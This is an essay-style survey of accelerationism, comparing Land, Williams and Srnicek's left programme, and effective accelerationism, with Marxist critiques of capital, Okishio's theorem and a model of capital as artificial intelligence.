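Williams and Srnicek wanted the acceleration Land described to benefit people ten years before Andreessen did, and they saw it as a socialist project. They blamed capitalism for holding technology back, whereas Andreessen and the effective accelerationists blame governments and cautious experts and regard capitalism as the best available means of advancing it. Both groups expect people to gain, although some effective accelerationists define "people" very loosely.

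### Speed and acceleration

*#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (Williams and Srnicek, 2013) begins with a list of emergencies, including climate change, scarce water and energy, the aftermath of the 2008 crash, and automation that was starting to reach intellectual work. Williams and Srnicek think the left had no answer to any of them. Social democrats wanted to return to the post-war economy of secure factory jobs. Williams and Srnicek think nobody can bring that economy back, and they don't miss it, since it depended on colonies abroad and on women's subordination at home. Activists had turned to what Williams and Srnicek call "folk politics", a local and leaderless style of protest built on marches and assemblies. They argue that this kind of protest can do little to a financial system that has no single location.

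Williams and Srnicek complain that Land confuses speed with acceleration. In physics, acceleration is any change in velocity, which includes direction as well as speed, so a cyclist who turns a corner at a steady ten miles an hour is accelerating. Williams and Srnicek think capitalism is more like a train running along a straight track at a steady 200 miles an hour, which is fast but not accelerating. Everything in capitalism moves faster each year, but firms still make whatever sells at a profit and most people still have to sell their time. They want a "navigational" acceleration, in which people can change where the process is heading.

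In medicine, for example, a company usually earns more from a pill that patients take every day for thirty years than from a new antibiotic, which patients take for a week and doctors prefer to keep in reserve. If its laboratories work twice as fast under the same rules, the company will mostly develop more daily pills. If a government pays for antibiotics differently, for instance with a large prize for each new one, the same laboratories will develop more antibiotics.

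In the essay *Escape Velocities* (2013), Williams connects this to two ideas of freedom. Negative freedom is the absence of interference, which Land wants for capital. Positive freedom is the ability to choose a goal and reach it. A driver on an empty motorway without exits has a lot of negative freedom because nothing is in the way, but little positive freedom because there is little choice of where to go.

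Land has a partial defence, because his "long-range" circuits redesign themselves as they grow, and an economy that went from steam to software has clearly done more than speed up. But the purpose of all that redesign was further growth. Williams and Srnicek think people should be able to choose the purpose, while Land thinks there is no other purpose and nobody who could choose one.

### Mark Fisher and the missing future

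The 2013 manifesto also makes the factual claim that capitalism has stopped delivering the technology it promises. Williams and Srnicek point to patent wars and an endless series of slightly better gadgets. Williams writes that the engine of innovation Land relied on "has run dry".

The idea owes a good deal to the British critic Mark Fisher, a former member of the CCRU at Warwick. Fisher argued that capitalism looks inventive while culture and politics stand still. In *Ghosts of My Life* (2014), he asks readers to imagine a recent record played on the radio in 1995 and doubts that it would startle anyone. By contrast, a jungle record from 1993 would have bewildered listeners in 1989. Elsewhere he described a society in which food banks exist alongside iPhones.

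Fisher restores the half of Deleuze and Guattari's account that Land had left out, in which capitalism rebuilds old forms while it dissolves others. Williams and Srnicek give the example of the 1980s, when the Thatcher and Reagan governments deregulated markets while preaching Victorian family values. They also cite the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that people would eventually work three hours a day. Instead, they say, work spread into the rest of life.

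Fisher's evidence comes mostly from popular music, and whether a song would surprise a radio listener is a poor measure of technological progress. The remark about gadgets now looks wrong. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, calculate that the difficulty of the tasks AI models could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Private companies did most of that work. The manifesto's weaker claim that capitalism directs technology "towards needlessly narrow ends" holds, because companies can develop AI quickly and still use it mainly to sell advertising and cut payrolls.

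### Project Cybersyn

Williams and Srnicek cite Project Cybersyn as an example of the experimental attitude they want. The British cybernetician Stafford Beer designed it for Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile between 1971 and 1973. Williams lists its four parts as an economic simulator, software that checked the performance of factories, an operations room, and a national network of telex machines connected to a single mainframe computer. Factories sent their figures by telex, the software checked for numbers outside the expected range, and managers could respond before a shortage spread.

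Beer used cybernetics in the opposite way from Land. Cybersyn was meant to regulate an economy as a thermostat regulates temperature, and its designers wanted the people in that economy to make the decisions. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used its telex network to find out where goods were short and which vehicles were still running. The project ended after the army overthrew Allende the following September.

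Williams and Srnicek attribute the failure of Cybersyn, and of similar Soviet experiments with linear programming, to the political and technical limits of the time. They may be right, but this also makes Cybersyn very weak evidence. It showed that a government can use fast information well in an emergency, but it did not run long enough to show whether planners with better computers could replace prices, a question economists have disputed for a century.

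Williams and Srnicek want to combine central planning with looser networks, and they define democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", more than by votes and meetings. They also say that secrecy and hierarchy have a place in effective politics. This worried some readers on the left. In *On Accelerationism*, the Stanford media scholar Fred Turner (2016) finds them oddly comfortable with top-down management. Galloway, in *Brometheanism*, calls their approach paternalistic and exactly what dot-com entrepreneurs would like the left to offer. Williams and Srnicek say little about how the public could overrule the planners, though neither objection shows that planning must be undemocratic.

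### The end of work as a demand

Srnicek and Williams turned the manifesto into a programme in *Inventing the Future* (2015). They demand full automation, a shorter working week and a basic income, which is a regular payment to everybody whether or not they have a job. They also demand a weaker work ethic, so that people stop believing they have to earn the right to live by working hard.

The first three demands support one another. Suppose a car-washing machine costs £50,000 a year to run, and the three people who do the job now are paid £15,000 each. The owner keeps them because their wages total only £45,000. If a basic income allows them to turn down any job that pays less than £20,000, keeping them would cost £60,000, so the owner buys the machine. The owner automates by choice, and the three former car washers still have the basic income to live on.

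Land describes the same calculation of costs but treats the end of labour as something that happens to workers, whereas Srnicek and Williams want to use the calculation to promote automation. They don't expect full automation to arrive by itself, because employers have little reason to buy machines wherever people are poor enough to work for less. So they make automation a demand and would change wages and public policy to bring it about.

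Not everyone on the left has kept to this distinction. Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) is a popular book in the same spirit. Gordon (2021) notes in *Left Accelerationism, Transhumanism and the Dialectic* that Bastani calls the coming society "inevitable and near at hand" and, within a page or so, describes it as a politics and not an inevitable future. These descriptions conflict because nobody has to organise for a future that is inevitable.

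The work ethic is the hardest of the four to change, since no government can abolish it by law. The manifesto proposes copying an opponent, the Mont Pelerin Society. Friedrich Hayek and other free-market thinkers founded the society in 1947, when their ideas were deeply unfashionable, and spent about thirty years developing them before governments took them up. Williams and Srnicek want the left to build institutions with the same patience, bring media under more popular control and form new alliances among insecure workers.

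The programme doesn't fully resolve a problem with basic income. The income strengthens workers by letting them refuse a job, but only while the employer needs somebody to do it. Once the machine washes the cars, the three people have an income but no leverage over the owner. Their income then depends on the state, and on their power to make the state keep paying. The manifesto's warning that technology is "never sufficient without socio-political action" applies here.

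### Objections to the left programme

Land objects that nobody can separate technology from capital. In a 2017 passage quoted by Blaze Media, he denied any distinction between destroying capitalism and intensifying it. Williams and Srnicek reply that today's networks of production, finance and transport favour capitalist uses, but that people can rebuild them for other purposes. For example, a system that tracks a retailer's stock could also track a health service's medicines.

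The space programmes of the 1960s, which Williams admires, are a fair test of Land's claim. The Soviet and American governments put people into orbit without any prospect of profit, so technology can advance very quickly outside the market. But the programmes shrank when politicians cut their budgets in the 1970s. A profitable business can pay for its own next stage, while a public programme has to persuade politicians to fund it again every few years. Land's claim is therefore weak if it is about how fast technology can advance, but much stronger if it is about technology that drives its own growth. Williams and Srnicek could accept that, since having to justify the funding repeatedly is a large part of what they mean by steering.

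O'Sullivan (2014), in *The Missing Subject of Accelerationism*, is more sympathetic but raises a related problem. He thinks left accelerationists struggle to distinguish their progress from ordinary capitalist development because they don't say who is supposed to bring that progress about. Marx gave this role to the industrial working class. Williams and Srnicek deny that a ready-made global working class exists and speak of forming one from people in insecure jobs, but they say less about how to do so.

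The philosophers Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim (2023) make a more basic criticism in *Prometheus and Gaia*. They compare "Futurists", who put their faith in boundless technology, with ecological pessimists, who put theirs in the balance of nature. They argue that both groups subordinate human welfare and reason to something alien, and that Futurists would leave humanity as we know it behind as a "parochial relic".

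The left accelerationists that Fluss and Frim name in their chapter *Accelerationism* (2022) are the philosophers Ray Brassier and Reza Negarestani and the feminist collective Laboria Cuboniks. The criticism fits Negarestani better than it fits the demand for a shorter working week. Williams describes Negarestani's project as a "perpetual Copernican revolution", in which new knowledge keeps overturning our picture of ourselves. If reason may endlessly revise what it means to be human, it is not obvious why anyone should give much weight to the needs of people alive today when they conflict with those of later versions of humanity.

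Williams and Srnicek can answer that they promise free time and an income to people who already exist, and that they describe their aim as completing the Enlightenment, the tradition Fluss and Frim want to defend. But in the manifesto they also look forward to a "properly alien future" and to escape from "our immediate bodily forms", so the criticism partly applies to them. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, sides with Fluss and Frim. He says accelerationists were right to question the left's fear of technology but mostly replaced that fear with an equally uncritical love of technology.

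Other critics ask who makes the machines. Fillip's essay *Decapitalism Left Scarcity and the State* reads the movement's fondness for spaceships as a wish to depend on neither finite resources nor other people's labour. O'Neill and colleagues point out that AI supply chains use large amounts of insecure data work in poorer countries, while a few companies in rich ones collect most of the value. Full automation would in principle free those workers too, but people would first have to mine the metals for a great deal of new hardware and assemble it.

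Gordon argues that the programme also skips class struggle. Srnicek and Williams say a basic income would overturn the imbalance of power between labour and capital. Gordon replies that this imbalance is essential to capitalism, so overturning it would mean overturning capitalism, and owners would resist a payment capable of doing that. This is a fair objection to the size of the claim, but a modest basic income could still help people refuse bad jobs without ending capitalism.

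The movement has faded. Srnicek told Triple Ampersand (2018) that the word "accelerationism" had become useless because it could mean anything to anyone, and that he saw no common project with left and right branches. By late 2025 Noys could find very few remaining left accelerationists, though he found that the idea survived among corporate leaders.

### An announcement on Twitter

In May 2022 a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism" on Twitter. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, some of his peers were enthusiastic and others asked what it was. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum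 computing at Google.

Jezos described the group's origins in a conversation with Andreessen and others, transcribed on diyhpl.us as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He used anonymous accounts to join audio chats on Twitter, where he met another pseudonymous user, bayeslord. They talked about the meaning of life and made fun of effective altruists and AI safety researchers, whom they saw as hall monitors trying to control everybody else.

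On 10 July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published the movement's theory, which they called a "physics-first view", in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start with the origin of life and end with a case against regulating AI.

### From heat to markets

Jezos and bayeslord build on the physicist Jeremy England's idea of "dissipative adaptation". Under the right conditions, matter that keeps receiving energy from an outside source, such as sunlight, can fall into arrangements that are good at absorbing this energy and releasing it as heat. A simpler, related process occurs in a pan of water on a stove. As the heat increases, the water organises itself into rolling currents, which carry heat upwards faster than still water could.

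The *Notes* extend this idea step by step. Living things capture free energy, which is energy that can do work, and use it to maintain and copy themselves. Evolution favours those that do this well. Intelligence lets an organism find new sources of energy within its lifetime, without waiting for evolution. Groups such as companies and states behave like larger organisms and compete for resources, and markets move resources towards the groups that are useful to civilisation. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and they credit Land with the idea in a footnote.

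They claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. The exponential comes from a theorem associated with the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. In a simplified form, it compares the probability of a microscopic process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(*Q*/*kT*)

Here *Q* is the heat released into the surroundings, *T* is their temperature and *k* is a constant of nature. If *Q* is ten times *kT*, the forward process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. A bacterium releases far more heat than that when it divides, so two bacteria practically never merge back into one.

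The theorem therefore explains why growth is hard to undo. It does not show that a future full of bacteria is more likely than one with none, let alone that a large civilisation is more likely than a small one. Comparing two outcomes also requires knowing how easily matter can reach each of them and how quickly each falls apart. Mars has had sunlight for over four billion years, and nobody has found life there. The claim that "physics favours growth" goes well beyond the physics, even as a forecast.

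Jezos and bayeslord base their case against regulation partly on biology. The statistician Ronald Fisher showed in 1930 that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. The same arithmetic applies to firms. Suppose half of an industry grows at 20% a year and the other half doesn't grow at all. The average growth rate is 10%, but after a year the faster firms make up about 55% of the industry, and the average has risen to 11%. If the two halves grow at 15% and 5% instead, the average rises only to about 10.25%. Halving the difference in growth rates cuts the improvement to about a quarter, so a regulator who makes all firms alike also stops this improvement.

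They add that regulators rely on models simple enough for people to understand, that information decays as it passes up a hierarchy, and that a corrupt official at the top can damage everything below. Much of this restates Hayek in the vocabulary of control engineering, and it is a reasonable warning against detailed central control.

The argument has two gaps. First, selection improves whatever helps a firm grow, which may be a better product or a more addictive one. Second, selection works only if something survives the failures. If ten airlines try ten designs and one crashes, the industry can learn from the crash. But if a single experiment could ruin everybody, variety makes it more likely that someone will run it, and nobody would be left to learn from the result. People who fear advanced AI think it could be such an experiment, so an argument that depends on failures being survivable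 cannot reassure them.

### Is growth good because physics favours it?

In the *Notes*, Jezos and bayeslord predict growth, but they also want to follow the "will of the universe" and help the process along. A tendency in nature is not a reason to support it, just as gravity is not a reason to let an aircraft fall.

A reader who commented under the *Notes* made the point with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but tells her that it is the will of the universe for her to die, so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can nourish younger living things. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that gives her no reason to refuse treatment.

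The founders might make two replies. The first is that they already value life and intelligence, and recommend growth as the way to preserve them, since most of the free energy in the universe lies beyond the Earth. This is a respectable position, but it no longer derives its values from physics. Anyone who wants to preserve intelligence has to judge from evidence about particular technologies whether unrestricted growth will do so, and may well decide to go slowly with a dangerous one.

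The other reply is that civilisations that grow will displace those that don't, so restraint is pointless. But predicting who will win doesn't justify giving up restraint. Farmers weed their fields because weeds would otherwise displace the wheat. If the universe favoured growth so strongly, it would also be hard to see why growth needs a movement to support it. Land has the same problem when he campaigns for a process he considers unstoppable.

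In economics, utility means how well people's preferences are satisfied, whereas free energy is a measurable physical quantity that has nothing to do with anyone's welfare. Jezos and bayeslord obscure much of this difference when they write about converting free energy into utility on ever grander scales, as if one were a processed form of the other. A forest fire releases a forest's energy far faster than the animals living there would, but few people would say it increases utility.

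They also say openly that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and some of them call themselves post-humanists because they think intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach the stars. They dismiss the fear that unconscious machines might replace conscious beings, arguing that such "zombies" would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. But they give no evidence that consciousness helps a system to compete, and a machine that does the same work without it might even be cheaper to run.

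Many supporters have never endorsed any of this. A commenter in *What is up with e acc*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, says that most of them just like new technology, expect it to lengthen and improve people's lives, and see opponents of AI much as they would see opponents of penicillin. Andreessen wrote the best-known statement of this more ordinary view.

### Andreessen's techno-capital machine

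Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, argues mainly from economics and makes little use of thermodynamics. In the paragraph that Gizmodo quotes, he describes a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upwards without end. He argues that trade lets people specialise in what they do comparatively well, which lowers prices and leaves buyers with money to spend on other things. Since human wants are endless, entrepreneurs keep inventing new goods and need people as well as machines to make them, so work changes but does not run out.

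The loop is the same as Land's, but Andreessen argues that most of the gains go to the public. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create. On that estimate, about 98% goes to other people, largely through lower prices. In remarks reported by Mother Jones, he calls innovation in a market system "inherently philanthropic", and Jezos goes further, calling charity a waste because, unlike a company, it does not sustain itself and grow.

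Nordhaus's figure describes the past, when most people who bought cheaper goods also earned wages. A 90% fall in prices makes a person with a steady income ten times richer in real terms, but it does nothing for someone with no income. Andreessen's claim about who benefits therefore depends on his claim that people will always have paid work. Williams and Srnicek expect work to disappear, so their plan needs a basic income.

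In a passage reproduced in Silicon Florist's *a16z releases techno optimist manifesto* (2023), Andreessen concedes that machines take decisions away from people, but argues that material abundance gives people more freedom than they lose. He is therefore less naive about control than his critics sometimes suggest. His claim about freedom is a judgement about a trade-off, and many people who use labour-saving appliances would agree with it. He also insists that people will always be the masters of technology, but he only asserts this, and Land would contradict it.

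He also argues that because AI will save lives, anyone who slows it down is responsible for the deaths it would have prevented. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves out the deaths that AI might cause. Suppose a year's delay leads to a million deaths. If going ahead without the delay adds a small probability of a disaster that kills all eight billion people, the expected deaths are equal when that probability is one in 8,000. Andreessen's conclusion follows if the added risk is well below this but not if it is well above, so the disagreement is about the size of the risk.

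Effective accelerationists mostly think the risk is tiny, and many expect markets to keep it that way. A commenter under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, another LessWrong post, considers this the real difference between them and their opponents. On this view, a company whose AI misbehaves will lose its customers to one whose AI doesn't. That should work for faults that customers notice and can avoid, but much less well when the harm falls on people who aren't customers or comes too late for anyone to switch. O'Neill and colleagues object that effective accelerationists want an eighteenth-century economic system to manage twenty-first-century technology. The system's age is a weak argument against it, but they also point out that competition rewards companies for speed and profit, which can conflict with safety.

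### Agreement and disagreement with Land

Jezos and bayeslord share more with Land than Andreessen does. They agree with Land that capitalism is a form of intelligence, that nobody can control it from above, and that it is heading for a technocapital singularity in which biology has no special place. Land doesn't claim that this is good for anyone, while Jezos and bayeslord expect it to bring more life and more consciousness, on Earth and beyond it. Andreessen keeps the idea of capitalism as a machine but leaves out the singularity's threat to people.

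The founders have not become more cautious in public, even as disputes over slowing AI have divided the industry in 2026. Andreessen was an official White House adviser by 2025, according to Sobchak. On 1 January 2026 his firm reissued an October 2023 episode, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, and labelled it "Perennial". In it he and Horowitz, his business partner, answer listeners' questions and defend technology as a source of abundance against what they see as the prevailing pessimism.

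| | Land | Williams and Srnicek | Effective accelerationists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | Capital itself, with people as its temporary host | Everyone, through free time and a guaranteed income | The public, for Andreessen; intelligence of any kind, human or machine, for Jezos and bayeslord |
| Who steers? | Nobody | The public, through planning and new institutions | Markets, though Andreessen says people remain the masters |
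| What happens to work? | Machines replace people once they are cheaper | People automate it on purpose and live on a basic income | Andreessen expects endless new jobs; Jezos and bayeslord leave the matter to the market |

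## The objection that capital is a relation between people

Accelerationists disagree about whom capitalism serves, but they all see it as a machine with its own momentum. Marxist critics reply that capital is a relation between people, in which some own the means of production and others have to work for them, and that it has only as much momentum as those people give it. If these critics are right, Land is wrong to treat capital as a creature, because it is a social arrangement and cannot escape from the people who make it up.

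### Noys on the dream of growth without workers

Noys's original definition of accelerationism, which e-flux quotes, described the French writers of the 1970s. Marx had written that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. According to Noys, these writers replied that "we must crash through this barrier by turning capitalism against itself". He called this an exotic variant of *la politique du pire*, the policy of making things worse in the hope that something better will follow.

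In *Malign Velocities*, Noys argues that accelerationists are also wrong about how capitalism works. Capitalists may dream of production that generates itself, turning money into more money without wages or strikes. Accelerationists mistake this dream for a description of the economy, which makes them "fetishists of capital". Real businesses depend on labour yet keep trying to get rid of it, which is why Marx called capital "the moving contradiction". Noys thinks accelerationists resolve the contradiction only in imagination, by merging the worker with the machine.

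He gives the example of Detroit's car plants, where radical black workers in the 1970s disputed the claim that automation was transforming production. They said the company was often just running the line faster, in unsafe conditions. Anyone who looked only at the output figures would have credited the machines with work that people were doing under pressure.

Noys makes a similar point about one of Land's favourite images for capital, the Shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror story *At the Mountains of Madness*. In the story, an older race bred the Shoggoths as beasts of burden, and the Shoggoths eventually rebelled. Noys complains that accelerationists use the image of the monster but forget that it was made for slave labour.

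His other main criticism is that the acceleration they promise is "always just out of reach". When a boom ends in a crash, an accelerationist can say that the boom did not go far enough, so no crash ever counts as evidence against the theory. After 2008 many people blamed the crisis on state spending and regulation that had supposedly held capitalism back, and Noys finds the same excuse in the work of Land's group. Noys also thinks much of the speed was an illusion. In his account, returns on investment had been declining since the 1970s, while computerised finance made a slowing economy look fast. *A Marxist heresy?* compares this kind of acceleration to the production of commodities, in which what seems new keeps turning out to repeat the same thing.

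This view of technology was reasonable in 2014 but is much harder to defend now. In late 2025 the editors of the magazine *n+1* still predicted that AI's improvement would stall. Villarreal (2026), in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, answers them from the left. He points out that AI models have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and that AI agents can now break into real computer systems. Noys doubted that capitalism would release anyone from work, and these advances don't show that it is about to, but critics of accelerationism can no longer assume that the technology will fail to arrive.

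Noys's more recent criticism does not depend on that. In a preface published in November 2025, he warns that accelerationism, like Italian Futurism before it, risks turning technology "from a social reality into a mythic force". People who see technology as a force to merge with stop asking who controls it (or, as Marxists used to put it, who controls the means of production), even though the question becomes more pressing when the technology is a very capable AI.

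### Fetishism

Noys calls accelerationists fetishists, using a term of Marx's. European writers had used "fetish" for an object that worshippers believed to have powers of its own. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx argued that people in market societies make a similar mistake about the goods they buy and sell.

A shirt has a price because cotton growers, machinists and bakers who never meet exchange the products of their work. On a desert island it would still have a weight but no price. Yet when a shirt costs £20 and a loaf of bread £2, these prices seem to belong to the shirt and the loaf just as their weights do. The workers' relation to one another appears to them as a relation between things, in which one shirt is worth ten loaves.

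The mistake is even easier to make with capital. If someone puts £1,000 in a savings account at 5%, it becomes £1,050 after a year without the saver doing anything. Growth looks like a property of money, just as bearing pears, in Marx's comparison, is a property of pear trees. Meanwhile, a borrower has employed people, sold what they made for more than it cost, and paid part of the difference as interest.

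Marx's best illustration is the story of a Mr Peel, who took £50,000 worth of supplies and 3,000 working people from England to the Swan River colony in Western Australia. Land was easy to get there, so the workers didn't have to work for him. In Marx's telling, Peel was soon left without a servant to make his bed or fetch him water from the river. He still had his supplies, but they were no longer capital. They had been capital in England because the people around him had no land or tools and had to work for someone who did.

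On this view, technology's apparent momentum also comes from relations between people. Sharzer (2018), in *Accelerationism and the Limits of Technological Determinism*, cites the Marxist economist Ernest Mandel, who criticised those who treat technology as "completely independent of all human objectives and decisions". One of Sharzer's examples is watermelon growing in nineteenth-century Russia. According to Lenin, growers produced more melons than local people would buy, and capitalists built railways to reach customers further away. Someone who knew only the engineering might think that technology alone drove the spread of the railways.

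People who understand that capital is a relation between people are still subject to its power, and still have to pay rent. But understanding this does suggest where they could reduce that power. If capital's power comes from people's dependence on wages, then public services and benefits that reduce this dependence should weaken it. Noys admits that campaigns against privatisation and outsourcing are less glamorous than space travel, but recommends them for this reason.

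Land could accept most of this. His argument does not require money to have magical powers, and a relation can have effects that none of the people in it wanted. Peel's workers could walk away in Australia but not in England, and most people today are closer to the workers' situation in England. The objection defeats Land only if the people in the relation are irreplaceable.

Some of them already have substitutes. One company can own another, and software can buy and sell shares. The state may be harder to replace. In Communis' *The Dead Labour of Thought* (2026), the text of a talk given in London that November, Alberto Toscano asks how an industry that needs such enormous investments and so much energy and water could fail to turn to the state as its "ultimate guarantor". This is a rhetorical question, not a finding, but the US government's part in the Stargate Project, as Lê describes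 it, fits his suggestion. If Toscano is right, the state that Land regards as a brake also helps keep AI investment going.

As for the workers, Marx had a specific argument that no machine could take their place.

### Can there be profit without workers?

According to Marx, a machine adds no more value to its products than it cost to make. A loom that cost £1,000 and wears out after weaving 1,000 blankets adds £1 to the value of each. But workers add more value in a day than they receive in wages. Marx called the difference "surplus value" and thought all profit came from it. If he was right, an owner who replaces workers with machines removes the source of profit.

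Marx measured the rate of profit as surplus value divided by everything the owner has laid out:

rate of profit = *s* / (*c* + *v*)

Here *c* is spending on machinery and materials, *v* is wages and *s* is surplus value. The table assumes that workers always produce a surplus equal to their wages.

| Machinery (*c*) | Wages (*v*) | Surplus (*s*) | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
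| 95 | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Owners move down this table because the first one to do so makes extra profit. An owner who installs a better machine can make blankets more cheaply than anyone else and still sell them at the old price. Rivals then buy the same machine, the price falls, and the extra profit disappears. Every owner is left with more machinery and fewer workers than before, although each acted sensibly.

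Paying workers less would not solve the problem for long. In the second row, the workers add 10 of new value, 5 for themselves and 5 for the owner. Even if they worked for nothing, the owner would make a profit of only 10 on an outlay of 95, or about 10.5%, little more than half the original rate.

This account of the economy is very different from Land's. As Sharzer explains, falling profits cause crises, and recovery comes through unemployment that lowers wages, moving production elsewhere, or recessions and wars that destroy old machinery. Capital remains dependent on workers, and dismissing them leads to trouble, after which accumulation has to start again.

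The argument has an obvious weakness, which Marx knew about. Better technology also makes machines cheaper. If the machinery in the second row came to cost 20 instead of 95, the owner would make 5 on an outlay of 25, and the rate would be back at 20%.

In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved a more damaging result, that replacing labour with machinery can raise the rate of profit. An economy that produces only grain, and uses grain for everything, shows how. To harvest 100 tonnes, it uses 50 tonnes as seed and as fuel for its machines and pays another 30 to its workers. That leaves a profit of 20 tonnes on an outlay of 80, or 25%. A new machine then raises seed and fuel to 60 tonnes for the same harvest but cuts the wage bill to 10. The outlay is now 70 tonnes and the profit is 30, or about 43%. Machinery has replaced labour, as Marx expected, but the rate of profit has gone up.

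The rate of profit could hardly have fallen in this economy, since no owner would install a machine that raised costs. Okishio showed that the same holds in an economy with many industries. If firms adopt only methods that lower their costs at current prices, and real wages do not change, the general rate of profit will not be lower once prices have settled. It can still fall if workers win higher wages, but the fall is then caused by their bargaining power rather than by the machines.

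In 1898 the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev imagined an economy in which machines make everything, including more machines, and found that it could still yield a profit. If the grain economy had no workers, seed and fuel would rise to 70 tonnes and wages would fall to zero. The harvest would still be 100 tonnes and the owner would still keep 30, so the rate of profit would remain 43%.

This seems to contradict the last row of the table, where profit is zero, but that row values the machinery at 100. In Marx's theory, machinery gets its value from the human labour that went into it. When machines have built all the machines, that labour is zero, and so is the value of the machinery. The rate of profit is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The 0% describes at most the first generation of fully automatic factories, which people built.

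A Marxist can reply that 30 tonnes of grain are a surplus but not surplus value. For Marx, value is how people who produce separately compare their labour. Without labour to compare, there would be rich people with robots but no capitalism, just as a medieval lord whose fields ploughed themselves would not be a capitalist. But the robots would keep building robots whether or not the system counted as capitalism. The reply only makes it true by definition that capital needs workers, much as Land defined capital as whatever sustains acceleration.

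Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff are Marxists, but in *Inhuman Power* (2019) they argue that AI is a kind of machine Marx could not have anticipated, because it increasingly approaches human powers of perception and reasoning, at least in narrow areas. Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, describes their theoretical subject as a capitalist project "beyond and without human involvement". They consider whether a machine with general intelligence could count as a worker in Marx's sense. A weaver in Marx's day could learn to do almost any other job, but a loom could only weave. If this adaptability distinguishes labour from machinery, a machine that can learn any job counts as a worker, and capital could still have labour after replacing people.

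Villarreal reaches a similar idea by interpreting the labour theory of value in terms of information. He expects that by 2040 there will be "universal machines" that could do any kind of work, just as a computer can do any kind of calculation. He thinks they would bring "a new economic logic" and a new phase of class struggle, rather than simply a continuation of capitalism with fewer workers.

The argument from value therefore doesn't prove that capital must always need people. This supports Land's position, but only to a limited extent. An economy without workers is possible in theory, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether machines will ever be cheap and capable enough to create one.

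### Old investments as a brake

Some defenders of Marx reply that Okishio compared economies only after prices had settled, whereas real owners have already paid the old prices. For example, a company buys machinery for £100 million and earns £20 million a year from it. Two years later the same machinery costs £50 million, and competition has cut the earnings from it to £10 million. A newcomer who buys it now makes 20%, but the older company makes only 10% on what it spent. New technology has reduced the older company's rate of profit after all, and the company would have been better off if the technology had come later.

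Vincent Lê, who usually defends Land, bases an objection on this motive. He argues that firms hold technology back to protect the investments they have already made. Suppose a company earns £10 million a year from a plant it has paid for. A new kind of plant would cost £30 million and earn £12 million a year. The company would gain only an extra £2 million a year, so it would need 15 years to recover the cost. A newcomer with no old plant would gain the full £12 million and recover the cost in two and a half years. The older company may well prefer to buy the newcomer's patent and hold it without using it.

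This objection is awkward for Land because people can hold it without caring about human welfare. Someone who wants intelligence to grow as fast as possible could conclude that private ownership slows that growth. Williams and Srnicek reached much the same conclusion from the left when they complained about patent wars.

Land's best answer is competition, which Butler's fictional treatise also relied on. Its strength depends on how easily newcomers can enter an industry. Entry is easy for software that a few people can write at home, but hard where a single plant costs billions. Competition between AI companies is fierce at present. But if somebody finds a way to do without today's data centres, their owners will have a great deal to protect.

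### Can capital be an agent?

One can also accept that capital is a relation between people and still ask whether the relation as a whole can act. A company is a relation between people, and lawyers and economists treat it as an agent. It has aims, keeps records, changes its plans when circumstances change, and can long outlive its founders. But an economy has no board of directors and no plan, so anyone who calls capital as a whole an agent needs a further argument.

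The computational researchers Carissimo and Korecki (2024) try to make the idea precise in *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*. They build their model from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward. A program learning chess observes the board, makes a move and eventually wins or loses. Over many games it comes to favour the moves that led to wins.

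In the model, capital consists of small units, like pennies. Each unit "affords" observations and actions, meaning it makes them available to whoever controls it. With £10 a person can read a newspaper and buy some seeds. With £10 billion a company can commission satellite pictures of every field in a country and build a fertiliser plant. Some actions produce new units, which afford further observations and actions. A person, company or state that controls a block of units is an "agent of capital", and the size of the block measures the agent's power to act.

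Each of these agents tries to accumulate more units, now and in the future. The model expresses this as a sum of rewards:

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the present reward, *r*₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about the future. If a step is a year and *γ* is 0.9, £100 in ten years' time counts for about £35 today. If *γ* is 0.5, it counts for about 10p.

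Carissimo and Korecki add that the agents have no fixed maximum to aim at, because the possible actions keep changing. For example, nobody could invest in software in 1900. The agents therefore pursue accumulation but can never work out the best strategy, which is close to what Land meant by "guidance into the unknown".

In the model, people can decide by calculation or by things they do not quantify, such as an ethical conviction. Carissimo and Korecki call capital artificially intelligent to the extent that its agents decide by calculation alone. Their example is a social media company's recommendation system, which takes in data about users and shows them whatever will keep them on the platform, because that brings in revenue. They consider AI systems the best agents of capital that people have yet created.

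Land's claim that capital *is* artificial intelligence becomes a matter of degree in this model. An economy of family farms that followed custom would have far less of this intelligence than one that left its investments to trading software. The model also gives humanist critics some support, since people can still refuse to decide by numbers.

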